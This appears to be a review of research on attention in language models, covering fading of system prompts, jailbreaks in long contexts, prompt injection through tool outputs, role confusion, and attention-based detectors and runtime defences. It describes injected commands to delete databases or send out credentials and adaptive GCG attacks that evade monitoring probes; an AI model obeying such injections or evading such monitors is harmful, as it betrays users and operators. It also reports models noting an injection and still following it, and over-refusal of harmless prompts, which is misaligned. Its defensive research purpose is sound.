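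A system prompt comes first, so every later turn competes with it for attention. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that models can drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and proposed that the cause is decaying attention to the prompt.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, derives how fast a prompt should fade. If a token attends equally to everything before it, a prompt of P tokens followed by t further tokens receives a share of

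P / (P + t)

which is close to P/t when t is large. A 100-token prompt gets 9% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000. Later tokens can also absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay. Xiang proves that, under certain conditions, relay slows the decline only by logarithmic factors. For trained models, the constant in the proof is too large for the result to predict anything at practical lengths.

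Xiang therefore also measured the decline by giving small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models two different prompts followed by identical text and comparing the resulting internal states. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^−0.55 to t^−0.7. At t^−0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference, whereas a 1/t decline would leave a tenth.

To test whether dilution caused the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the length of the text. This lowered the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer of Pythia-160M, so the prompt faded much more slowly. An equally strong boost to a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53. Boosting the prompt also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. A small Qwen model told to answer only in French did so throughout in 31% of samples, and a milder boost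 raised this to 94%. In a larger Qwen model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with length, so the benefit came from extra attention in general rather than from correcting the decline.

Xiang warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how much information from the prompt survives. They miss information relayed through other tokens, and in trained models, much of the attention to the prompt goes to attention sinks, which carry no information specific to that prompt. This is a problem for measures such as the one in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026), which uses average last-layer attention to the prompt to judge whether a model is losing track of its instructions.

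Behaviour need not keep getting worse as attention declines. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long conversations levels off, and that reminders can change where it settles. A model's own earlier answers may also help keep its behaviour stable. Xiang found that the language of a prompt could still be identified from text the model generated hundreds of tokens later, because each new sentence followed others in that language. By then, the prompt's details were no longer detectable.

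### Which experiments changed attention

| Study | Attention measured | What the experimenters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | To the unsafe sample | Attention itself, by hiding text and boosting selected heads |
| Xiang | To the prompt | Attention itself, by raising the prompt's scores |
| Zhao, Fu and colleagues | To the harmful request, relative to harmless prompt text | The output of selected heads |
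| Hu and colleagues | To the harmful request | The jailbreak text; attention only in their separate defence |
| Liu | To the correct sentence | The surrounding text, including whether the model could attend to it |

The two studies that changed attention to a chosen passage provide the best evidence that dilution has its own effects. But one studied classifiers and the other studied how long a prompt's influence lasts. Neither restored a chat model's attention to a harmful request during a jailbreak to see whether refusal returned.

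### Long contexts in agents

In larger models, refusal doesn't change consistently with context length. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) by adding up to 200,000 random tokens after harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10%. GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast didn't become more useful to an attacker, because at that length it also failed at harmless tasks. The team didn't measure attention, but dilution of the harmful request alone can't easily explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused more often.

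*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 leading models on harmful requests broken into fragments and scattered through contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. Each model then gets a neutral question that requires combining the fragments. Failure on this test needn't involve dilution, because a model could attend to every fragment and still not recognise that together they form a harmful request.

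Dilution may matter more when an agent's own tools supply the extra text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied models that handle images and text. One, Qwen3-VL, refused to explain how to disable a door lock when it had no tools, but explained it after five tool calls. Repeating the original request and image later in the process reduced such failures. This fits the dilution account, since repetition gives the request a larger share of attention, but it also moves the request closer to the answer, which could contribute to the improvement.

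## How injected instructions draw attention from the user's task

The text that an agent's tools return can dilute the user's request. It may also contain instructions, and nothing in the design of a transformer stops the model from following them.

### One sequence for instructions and data

An assistant may receive text from its developer, its user, a web page and an email, and these sources deserve very different levels of trust. As Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the same layers process all of this text as a single token sequence. The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. Template tokens mark where each speaker begins and ends, but they belong to the same sequence, and the model has to learn in training how much they should matter. Although an application can delete forged markers from an email, it can't delete every ordinary sentence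 that sounds like a user's request.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email about a meeting, and an attacker has planted a sentence in the email telling the assistant to delete a database. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example.

The assistant's software joins the system prompt, the request and the email into one sequence. Like a GCG suffix, the planted sentence comes after the request, so it can't change the request's vectors. It can affect only later tokens, most importantly the last one before the answer.

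At that token, some heads respond mainly to instructions. Suppose the request has a weight of 6 out of a total of 8 in one of these heads, as in the earlier worked example, so it gets 75% of the attention. If the planted sentence matches the same query and has a weight of 8, the total rises to 16. The planted sentence then gets 50% of the attention, and the request's share falls to 37.5%. If this happens in enough heads, the answer may start with a call to the database tool instead of a summary. The email also stays in the context, so an agent that doesn't follow the planted sentence at one step can still follow it later.

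The model has to read the email to summarise it, so hiding the email wouldn't work. An accurate summary might mention that the email asks for a deletion. Some heads should therefore attend to the planted sentence. The danger arises when the heads that determine which task the model performs attend to that sentence instead of the user's request.

### The distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that some attention heads in Llama-3-8B shift attention from the original instruction to an injected one, which they called the distraction effect. They compared prompts that contained ordinary data with prompts whose data included an injected instruction. For each head, they added up the attention that the last prompt token gave to the tokens of the original instruction. In some heads, particularly in the early and middle layers, this total was much lower for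 the prompts with an injected instruction.

To identify the affected heads, they required a wide gap between the two sets of prompts. A head qualifies if

μ(normal) − 4σ(normal) > μ(attacked) + 4σ(attacked)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the original instruction. A head that averages 60% on normal prompts and 20% on attacked ones qualifies if the standard deviations are 4 and 5 percentage points, because 44% is more than 40%. If both were 6 points, it would not. Thirty random sentences, with and without one simple attack, were enough to find these heads, and the same heads showed the effect on other datasets and attacks. (The team used them to build a detector.)

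Hung and colleagues also compared several attack templates and found that those with higher success rates left less attention, summed over all heads, on the original instruction.

This evidence is correlational. Adding any text to a prompt would take some attention from the instruction, and the stronger templates may just be longer. The shift in attention could also be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause. If the early layers have already led the model to adopt the injected task, later heads would need to attend to the injected words to carry it out.

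### Attention during an audit of two defences

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) make a comparison that holds length constant. They studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in text marked as data. StruQ trains the model on correct responses to inputs with and without injections. SecAlign trains it to prefer a response that follows the user over one that follows the injection.

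A GCG search run directly against SecAlign's version of Llama-3-8B succeeded on 6% of 50 prompts, or 12% with a larger budget. The audit instead attacked a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the defence's training), starting each search from the suffix found at the previous one. Success against the final model rose to 88%.

Researchers gave the final model the suffix from each checkpoint and measured the last prompt token's attention in the heads that show the distraction effect. Suffixes from the first few checkpoints changed this attention only slightly. Across checkpoints 10 to 50, it shifted quickly from the user's prompt to the injected instruction and its suffix, then stayed fairly stable with suffixes from later checkpoints. The search also used most of its steps between checkpoints 10 and 50.

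The user's prompt, the injected instruction and the length of the suffix stayed the same throughout, so added length can't explain the shift in attention. The search rewarded only the attacker's chosen output, not the shift itself. The analysis covers only successful attacks on one defended model. It also doesn't show whether a suffix from around checkpoint 50, which had already moved most of the attention, would have worked against the final model. If not, moving attention isn't enough for the attack to succeed.

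White-box attacks, which use a model's weights and internal values, have also targeted attention directly. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 70% for such attacks against StruQ and SecAlign. One would expect this if attention helps to cause these failures, although new text can change much else inside the model.

### Role confusion

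Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) instead argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that an injection succeeds because the model represents it as coming from a trusted speaker, such as the user. The main problem in the email example would then be that the planted sentence looks to the model like the user's, not that it receives too much attention.

Role probes are linear classifiers that predict a token's role from the model's internal state at that token. To train them, researchers took neutral passages from web text and wrapped each one in the template tokens for different roles, such as user, tool output and the model's own reasoning. The passages were identical across roles, so the probes could learn only what the template tokens changed. A token's Userness is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role.

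The researchers then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open models. When they put users' messages inside tool-output markers, average Userness was still 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the average probability of tool output never exceeded 20%. How a message was written evidently affected these scores much more than the markers did.

The researchers tested whether Userness predicts successful attacks on an agent based on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to summarise web pages that contained a command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The command was always the same, but 212 templates framed it differently. Some presented it as the user's, while others presented it as tool output or gave no source. Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.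 The researchers measured Userness only on the command, so differences in the scores reflect how the framing changed the model's representation of the same words.

Userness also predicted success in a logistic regression that controlled for the role each template declared. Its coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). This makes it unlikely that Userness merely identifies templates that claim to come from the user. But the experiment used one model and one command, and a template that raises Userness may also draw more attention to the command.

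Ye and colleagues have more direct evidence that style matters, from attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. When they rewrote the fabricated reasoning in a plainer style but kept its argument, the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability the probe assigned to "own reasoning" fell from 79% to 29%. Because the researchers changed the style themselves, it must have affected success, but it could have done so partly through something other than the perceived role.

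Role confusion might also help explain why system prompts lose influence. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe scored text near the start of a sequence as system text even without the right markers. A correctly marked system prompt that began 100 tokens in scored only about 5% as system text. Later instructions might therefore carry less authority because of their position, as well as because other text competes with them for attention.

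### Does misjudged authorship cause the attention shift?

The two explanations overlap, because a token's vector can reflect the markers and words around it only if attention has carried that information there. Misclassifying the planted sentence as the user's could itself shift attention by changing the sentence's keys, so that heads that respond to user instructions attend to it more. In the email example, raising the planted sentence's score by 1 would increase its weight from 8 to about 22 and cut the request's share of attention from 37.5% to 20%.

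The perceived role of an injected sentence could instead change the sentence's value vectors. Attention heads would attend to the sentence no more than before, but what they copied from it would resemble a user's request, and this change wouldn't show up in the attention weights. A third possibility is that the attention shift has other causes and the perceived role is only a side effect.

An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by separately changing a successful injection's perceived role and the attention weights. The table shows the results expected if each possibility were the whole explanation.

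| Possibility | Make the injection look like tool output | Do the same, but keep the attacked attention weights | Restore only the normal attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged authorship causes the attention shift | Attention returns and the attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| Misjudged authorship acts separately, through values | Attack fails with little change in attention | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
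| Misjudged authorship is a side effect | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |

No one seems to have run all three tests, but several studies address parts of the question. Gupta and Tembey measured both signals on the same attacks in two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. An attention-based score separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.887, compared with 0.822 and 0.802 for a role-based score. Both scores were worse at separating failed attacks, so both seem to reflect an injection's influence as well as its presence. The role-based score measured resemblance to system text rather than Userness, which may have put role confusion at a disadvantage. The comparison also can't show which signal causes the other, and Gupta and Tembey call for causal interventions.

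Yu and colleagues edited a role signal in Qwen2.5-7B. They first computed a role direction, the average difference between the model's internal states for text that served as an instruction and text that served as data. They then took pairs of requests that needed different tools, a weather service and a calculator, and copied the component along this direction from one request to the other at the last token. At layers 18 to 22, this changed the chosen tool in 82% to 98% of pairs. At layers 8 to 16 it never did, even though a classifier could already identify the role from internal states at layers before the edits took effect.

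This result is limited evidence about role confusion because both requests in each pair came from the user, and the edit therefore didn't correct a mistake about who was speaking. In simulated Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against injected instructions, editing the same role direction left the attack success rate close to its original 34.6%. Editing a direction computed from runs where the injection hijacked the model and runs where the model resisted lowered the rate to 21.2%. If one general signal for "instruction" or "data" determined whether the model obeyed, editing the role direction should have worked better.

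In a separate set of 96 AgentDojo runs, Yu and colleagues compared places to apply a direction computed from hijacked and resisted runs. In Qwen, editing the injected text cut attack success by 56 percentage points, editing the last token before the model acted cut it by 53, and editing a random token cut it by about 1. The drop from editing the injected text shows that the text's representation matters, as role confusion predicts. But that edit could have changed the text's keys, values or both, and the team didn't test whether attention returned to the user's request.

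Experiments that block or increase attention to injected text suggest that this attention is partly why attacks succeed. *IterInject* (2026) reports that blocking attention to the injected text in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen3.5-27B reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when the block was in earlier layers and 3 when it was in later ones. Strongly increasing attention to the text in the same middle-to-late layers changed the outcome of 15 of 32 failed attacks. The sample is too small to say much about which layers matter most. Most of the successful attacks still worked despite the block, perhaps because the injected text could still influence the model through other layers.

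The depth at which the model commits to following an injection also matters, because later shifts in attention could be a consequence of that commitment. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, mostly with injections in the user's own message. They replaced the last token's internal state with the average state from attacks that the model had resisted. This had little effect in early layers, but in the last third of the network it reversed 77% to 92% of successful attacks. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the whole state at the most effective layer reversed 90.5% of attacks, while replacing only that layer's attention output reversed 21.4%. Most of the signal must therefore have reached the last token in earlier layers.

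That order is consistent with the distraction effect being a cause, since Hung and colleagues saw the effect particularly in the early and middle layers. But that layer pattern comes from Llama-3-8B, which Wen and colleagues didn't test, and on indirect injections their method reversed only as many attacks as a random vector did.

Changing attention alone can also make attacks much less successful, as Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Heads of Security* by training only gates that adjust how much each head attends to trusted and untrusted text. This result doesn't rule out role confusion, because a change to attention in early layers could also change whose words the planted sentence resembles. Early attention may well help determine that resemblance, and the resemblance may then affect how much attention later heads give the sentence.

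## Detecting attacks from attention weights

An operator can monitor a model for the shift in attention and stop the model before it answers, as long as the shift reliably occurs during attacks and seldom otherwise. This requires white-box access, so only the developer can do it for a closed model.

### How Attention Tracker works

Hung and colleagues, who discovered the distraction effect, used it to build a detector called Attention Tracker. It monitors only the attention heads that show the effect clearly, which the team identified using random sentences with and without a crude injection. An operator has to identify the heads only once per model.

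To check a new input, the detector looks at the last token of the prompt and computes a focus score for each of these heads:

focus = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

The ratio leaves out the chat template and the attention sink at the start. The detector averages the scores and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that the original paper defines the score as attention to the instruction alone, but the team's published code uses the ratio.

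Here is an example with invented numbers. A user asks for a summary of an email, and the detector monitors three heads. With an ordinary email, one head gives 30% of its attention to the request, 10% to the email and 60% to everything else. Its focus score is 30/40, or 0.75. The other two heads score 0.80 and 0.70, so the average score is 0.75. If an attacker plants an instruction in the email, the first head gives 12% to the request and 28% to the email, for a score of 0.30. The other two drop to 0.40 and 0.20, so the average falls to 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector passes the ordinary email and flags the one with the planted instruction.

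Detection depends heavily on which attention heads are used. In Llama-3-8B, averaging over every head gave an AUROC of 0.821 on one dataset. The team's selection rule kept about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three, and raised the AUROC to 0.986. A slightly stricter rule kept about one head and gave 0.869.

In the original tests on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the attention-based detector had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. Prompt-Guard, a trained text classifier from Meta, scored 0.97 and 0.75. The detector's results were strong for 2024, but one benchmark consisted of simple tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection, and neither involved an agent using tools.

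The detector doesn't need an extra run of the model, because the model computes attention weights anyway. However, fast attention software never stores the full table of weights, and Kawasaki and Lee found that storing it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Since the detector uses only the last token's weights, better code could probably avoid most of that increase.

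### Presence and influence

An injection can be present in the input without controlling the answer. In one test by Gupta and Tembey, the input contained a planted instruction for Gemma-4-26B to pose as an auditing bot and list users' passwords. The model's summary described this instruction as a jailbreak attempt. A detector that flagged the input would have correctly identified the attack, but blocking the answer would have denied the user a good summary.

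To see which of these things detectors pick up, Gupta and Tembey gave two open models 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls each, all in the same prompt format. Another model judged whether each attack had worked. Qwen3.6-35B followed 800 of the injections and Gemma 569. The comparison covered five signals, none of them trained on these outcomes. Two were Attention Tracker and a score based on role confusion. The others were:

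- PIShield, a linear classifier that reads the residual stream at the last prompt token and learns to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- An exposure probe, a similar classifier trained on agents' records to recognise when the latest tool result contained an injection.
- The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates internal states into words the model could go on to say, such as "injection" or "fraud".

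The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless controls.

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role-based score | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
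| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield have almost the same AUROC over all attacks (0.794 and 0.793), but Attention Tracker is much better at detecting attacks that succeed, and PIShield at detecting those that fail.

Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a model easily recognises a blatant injection and can therefore easily resist it, while a subtle one may get past it. PIShield learned to detect whether an injection is present, whereas attention at the last token is closer to measuring whether the injection influences the answer. An operator trying to identify attackers would want to know about presence, and one trying to prevent harm would mostly want to know about influence.

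A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a result from Dong and colleagues, who developed the exposure probe. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and the probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk and then failed to act defensively.

The successful and failed attacks also differ in wording, which could explain some of the pattern. Gupta and Tembey rewrote failed attacks to get more successes, adding a sentence that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These rewrites make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, and the extra sentence might draw attention. But the rewrites make up only 7% of the successes on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is just as large, so they can't be the main explanation.

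### Failure on long tool outputs

Injections can do the most damage in agents, and Attention Tracker has performed poorly there. Kawasaki and Lee tested it on tasks from AgentDojo, treating the user's request as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. The AUROC was 0.53 for Llama-3-8B, 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B, 0.50 for Phi-3-mini and 0.59 for Mistral-7B, all close to guessing or worse. It did reasonably well only on Gemma-2-9B, at 0.83. Kawasaki and Lee had fixed a bug in the original code that misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data, so that bug doesn't explain the low scores.

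They attribute the failure to long, structured tool outputs, which can lower the focus score without containing any attack. In the earlier example of an email with a planted instruction, the planted sentence had a weight of 8 and halved the request's share of attention. Harmless text with the same total weight would also halve it, so the detector can't distinguish the two. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data reduced the score only slightly, but they tested much simpler inputs. In Llama-3-8B, the scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped.

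Kawasaki and Lee didn't vary length while holding everything else constant, so it may be only part of the problem. They also found that 41.7% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B gave the user's request a larger share of attention when an AgentDojo injection was present. Attention Tracker excludes these heads because its selection rule keeps only heads whose attention to the request falls.

Their alternative, AttnDA, keeps every head and gives each one a weight:

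weight = (mean focus with attack − mean focus without attack) / (variance with attack + variance without attack)

The full formula has a small correction that keeps the weight stable when the variances are tiny. The detector multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results. A higher total means an attack is more likely. In another invented example, a head whose focus falls from 0.6 to 0.4, with a variance of 0.01 in both cases, gets a weight of −10. If both variances were 0.04, the weight would be −2.5, because the same drop would be less reliable evidence. A head whose focus rises from 0.3 to 0.4, with variances of 0.01, gets +5 and also contributes to detection.

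The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" detectors learned from artificial sentences like those in the original method, and "same source" detectors learned from other examples in the dataset being tested.

| Dataset | Examples | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same source | AttnDA, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single-turn) | 662 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
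| AgentDojo | 51 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 544 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

AttnDA's AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo suggests that attention contains information about these attacks, but not where Attention Tracker measures it. The learned weights don't transfer well. When AttnDA was trained on one of the other three datasets, its AUROC on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65. In Qwen2-1.5B, the weights learned from AgentDojo were almost unrelated to those learned from the other datasets, with cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17. An operator would therefore need to train AttnDA on examples of attacks on agents much like their own.

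Attention still transferred better than the model's hidden states. Across all 12 pairings of different training and test datasets, the average AUROC was 0.79 for AttnDA, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for a classifier that read the residual stream. This may be because attention shares contain less information about the particular words in a text, so a classifier is less able to memorise them.

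The 51 AgentDojo examples supplied both the training and the test data, and the 95% confidence interval for AttnDA's 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples. When the team resampled the training data, even the direction of the shift was unstable in about a quarter of Qwen's heads. InjecAgent has only 16 harmless examples, so each one determines at least a sixteenth of the AUROC.

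The AgentDojo scores may also be poor because Kawasaki and Lee counted every injection as an attack to detect, whether or not the model followed it. If the models ignored many of the injections, Gupta and Tembey's results suggest that Attention Tracker would score poorly. Labelling each attack by its outcome would show how much of the failure this explains.

### Predicting whether an injection will succeed

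Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained a detector on outcomes directly, to avoid blocking inputs that the model would have handled correctly. It computes the focus score for every head and feeds the scores to two linear classifiers. The existence probe estimates whether the input contains an injection. The breach probe, trained only on attacks, estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS blocks the input only if both estimates exceed their thresholds:

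block if P(injection present) > τ₁ and P(model follows it, given that it is present) > τ₂

The team tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. They also varied the application's prompt, from a bare statement of the task to one that repeated the task after the data and told the model to ignore instructions in the data.

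With the most basic prompt, 36% of attacks on Qwen3-8B's sentiment task succeeded when there was no defence. BASIS cut this to 1.6%, but also blocked 12.4% of the attacks that would have failed. Attention Tracker blocked every attack, including those that would have failed. With the two strongest prompts, none of the 500 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so BASIS's nearly perfect results there show only that it rarely blocked inputs unnecessarily.

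BASIS did worse on translation. On Qwen3-32B, it blocked 22% to 38% of the attacks that would have failed, depending on the prompt, and the successful attacks it missed made up 6% to 19% of all attacks. The method's benefit comes from training on whether attacks worked, and doesn't seem to depend on having two probes. Over all models and tasks, the breach probe predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.949 for a single classifier trained on harmless inputs and attacks together, and 0.707 for the existence probe.

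The attacks were quite uniform. Each came after the data, told the model to output one of about a hundred set phrases, and ended with the same sentence about the format of the answer. Both BASIS and Attention Tracker detected their presence with an AUROC of 1.000 in every model, whereas Attention Tracker's overall AUROC was 0.794 and 0.707 on Gupta and Tembey's more varied attacks. Perfect detection of such blatant injections is weak evidence that either method would detect subtle ones.

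The results also suggest that Attention Tracker does not always measure influence. With the strongest prompts, all 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B's sentiment task shifted attention enough to set off the detector, but the model still did the user's task every time. A shift of that size in those heads is therefore not enough for an injection to succeed. Attention Tracker may appear to measure influence when the failed attacks are weak or subtle, and the presence of an injection when every attack is blatant.

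The breach probe uses different heads from the existence probe, and more of them. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically relies on about 10 heads and the breach probe on 100 to 300. In the model whose heads the team mapped in most detail, the breach probe's heads were mainly in the middle and late layers. Attention that late could result from the model's commitment to the injection rather than cause it.

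Qin and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on Qwen3-8B, using one task and one moderately strong prompt. The attacker could see the probes' scores and searched for text that would make the injection succeed while lowering one probe's score. The most effective attack used GCG against the breach probe. Of 50 attempts, 45 would have succeeded without a defence, and 12 of those got past BASIS, for a success rate of 24% across all attempts. This was higher than the 10% success rate of ordinary attacks in the same set-up with no defence.

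BASIS blocked every successful injection in the other three adaptive tests, which used GCG against the existence probe and AutoDAN's readable text against each probe in turn. That is encouraging, because an attack needs to fool only one probe to get past BASIS. But each test had only 50 examples, and a perfect record on 50 could still come with a true miss rate of about 6%.

### Reading what heads write

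Yin and colleagues built a jailbreak detector based on what attention heads write into the residual stream rather than where they attend. It uses their finding that some heads keep signalling harm even when a jailbreak succeeds.

The detector projects each head's output at the end of the instruction onto the refusal direction. It subtracts the head's average score on harmless prompts and divides by the standard deviation to make heads with different scales comparable. It keeps the components whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3, averages their highest scores, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The list of components for Llama-3-8B has 1,055 entries, more than the model's 1,024 heads, so it presumably includes MLPs. The number of scores averaged ranges from 38 in Gemma-2-27B to 875 in Llama-3-8B.

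In the earlier example, a suffix reduced a head's attention to the harmful request from 75% to 19%. A detector that reads attention weights would measure a large drop. But suppose the suffix, which now gets 75% of the attention, also adds 4 units along the refusal direction per unit of attention, as the request does. The head then writes 3.75 units, more than the 3 it wrote before the attack, so a detector that reads outputs would still measure a strong signal. If an attack instead changed what the head copies from the request without changing the weights, a detector that reads weights would miss it, but one that reads outputs could detect it.

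Yin and colleagues tested the detector on ten sets of harmful and harmless prompts. They scored it by macro-F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The average score was 0.470 when they used Gemma-2-2B's refusals as the detector and 0.853 when they used its internal signal. The gap was widest on SALAD-Bench, a large collection of jailbreaks, where the scores were 0.270 and 0.976. The internal signal evidently flagged many harmful requests that the model went on to answer.

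The detector reached 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a classifier trained for the purpose. On the other six models it scored between 0.752 and 0.860. Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because they don't train a model, but it needs labelled prompts to choose the components and the threshold. They tested it on existing jailbreaks, not on ones optimised to evade it.

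False alarms are a bigger problem. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the Llama-3-8B version of the detector flagged 58% of the prompts. This was an improvement on the model itself, which wrongly refused 67%, but an operator who blocked every flagged prompt would still block most of the benchmark. The detector is also poorly suited to indirect prompt injections, which may contain nothing harmful.

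## Changing attention while the model runs

A detector can only flag a prompt, and the operator must then block it or let it through. A defence that changes attention while the model runs could stop an attack and still let the model answer harmless requests. Srivastava and Panda found that redirecting attention weakened refusal far more than removing heads did, which is a reason to correct where heads attend instead of switching suspect heads off. These defences don't require retraining, but most need white-box access.

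### Shrinking the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned their finding that GCG suffixes dominate the final template tokens into a defence called hijacking suppression. It has three steps:

1. List every contribution that a token in the user's prompt makes to a final template token, in every head and layer. Each contribution is the vector a head copies, multiplied by its attention weight.
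2. Pick the 1% of contributions with the highest attention weights.
3. Scale these to a tenth of their size.

Gemma2-2B has 26 layers with eight heads each, so a 40-token prompt followed by five template tokens produces 41,600 contributions, of which the method shrinks 416. The method requires only the position where the user's text ends and the template begins, so nobody has to mark the suffix.

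The team tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts for each model, about 60% of which originally succeeded. The success rate fell to 9.3% in Gemma2-2B, 16.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The models lost 1.0 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval, which compares their answers to ordinary requests with another model's, and at most 1.0 point on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The wording of the AlpacaEval answers changed more than their scores did. Its overlap with the original answers averaged 0.55 to 0.70, where 1 means identical.

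These results also suggest that suffixes work partly through the content copied from them, and not only by taking attention from the request. Attack success drops even though the method, like the modified knockout proposed earlier, acts after softmax and so doesn't give the suffix's attention back to the request. Gemma2 rescales each attention output to a standard length, which would restore some of the request's influence, but Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 don't. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the top 1% can include contributions from the request itself, and a failed attack isn't always a refusal.

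### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues, who found that attention to the harmful request falls as a jailbreak develops, proposed a defence called Attention Sharpening. It divides every attention score by a temperature T below 1 before softmax, so that a token with score s gets the unnormalised weight

exp(s/T)

Dividing the attention scores by a temperature T below 1 widens the gaps between them and gives the highest-scoring tokens an even larger share. At T = 0.5, each token's new weight is proportional to the square of its original weight. The method applies to all heads and layers and doesn't require anyone to mark text. It redistributes attention within the prompt, leaving the prompt's total share unchanged.

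Sharpening helps the request only if the request's tokens already score higher than the attacker's. Suppose the request is a single token with weight 6, the rest of the prompt is two tokens with weight 1 each, and the suffix has a total weight of 24. Before sharpening, the request gets 6/32 of the attention, or 19%. If the suffix is 24 tokens with weight 1 each, squaring the weights raises the request's share to 36/62, or 58%. If the suffix is one token with weight 24, squaring lowers the request's share to 36/614, or 6%.

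Hu and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can fail whether attention concentrates on the request or on the jailbreak text. In the first case, the model may detect the harm and refuse. In the second, it may attend too little to the request to give a relevant harmful answer. This protects against harm but doesn't restore refusal.

The team collected successful jailbreaks made with GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another. Sharpening reduced their pooled success rate from 100% to 75% in Mistral-7B, 53% in Qwen2.5-7B, 47% in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in Gemma2-9B. The average AlpacaEval score fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. The method needs no extra model runs or memory.

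Two older defences that alter the prompt's tokens give some indirect support for the idea. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt, and Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that seem most responsible for the model's willingness to comply. As Hu and colleagues made either defence stronger, attention to the harmful request recovered and fewer attacks succeeded. But both defences also damage the jailbreak text, and that damage alone could stop the attack.

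Hijacking suppression shrinks the contribution of a suffix token with a very high score, while sharpening gives that token more attention. Yet both make attacks less successful, so they probably don't both work simply by restoring attention to the request. Counting refusals separately from irrelevant answers, and measuring attention to the request after sharpening, would help explain how sharpening works.

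### Sharpening for long inputs

Sharpening works better against dilution by harmless filler, because the filler rarely scores higher than the unsafe text. In the earlier example, a token that scores 5 above the rest gets 0.5% of the attention among 32,000 tokens. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 10 and raises the token's share to about 41%.

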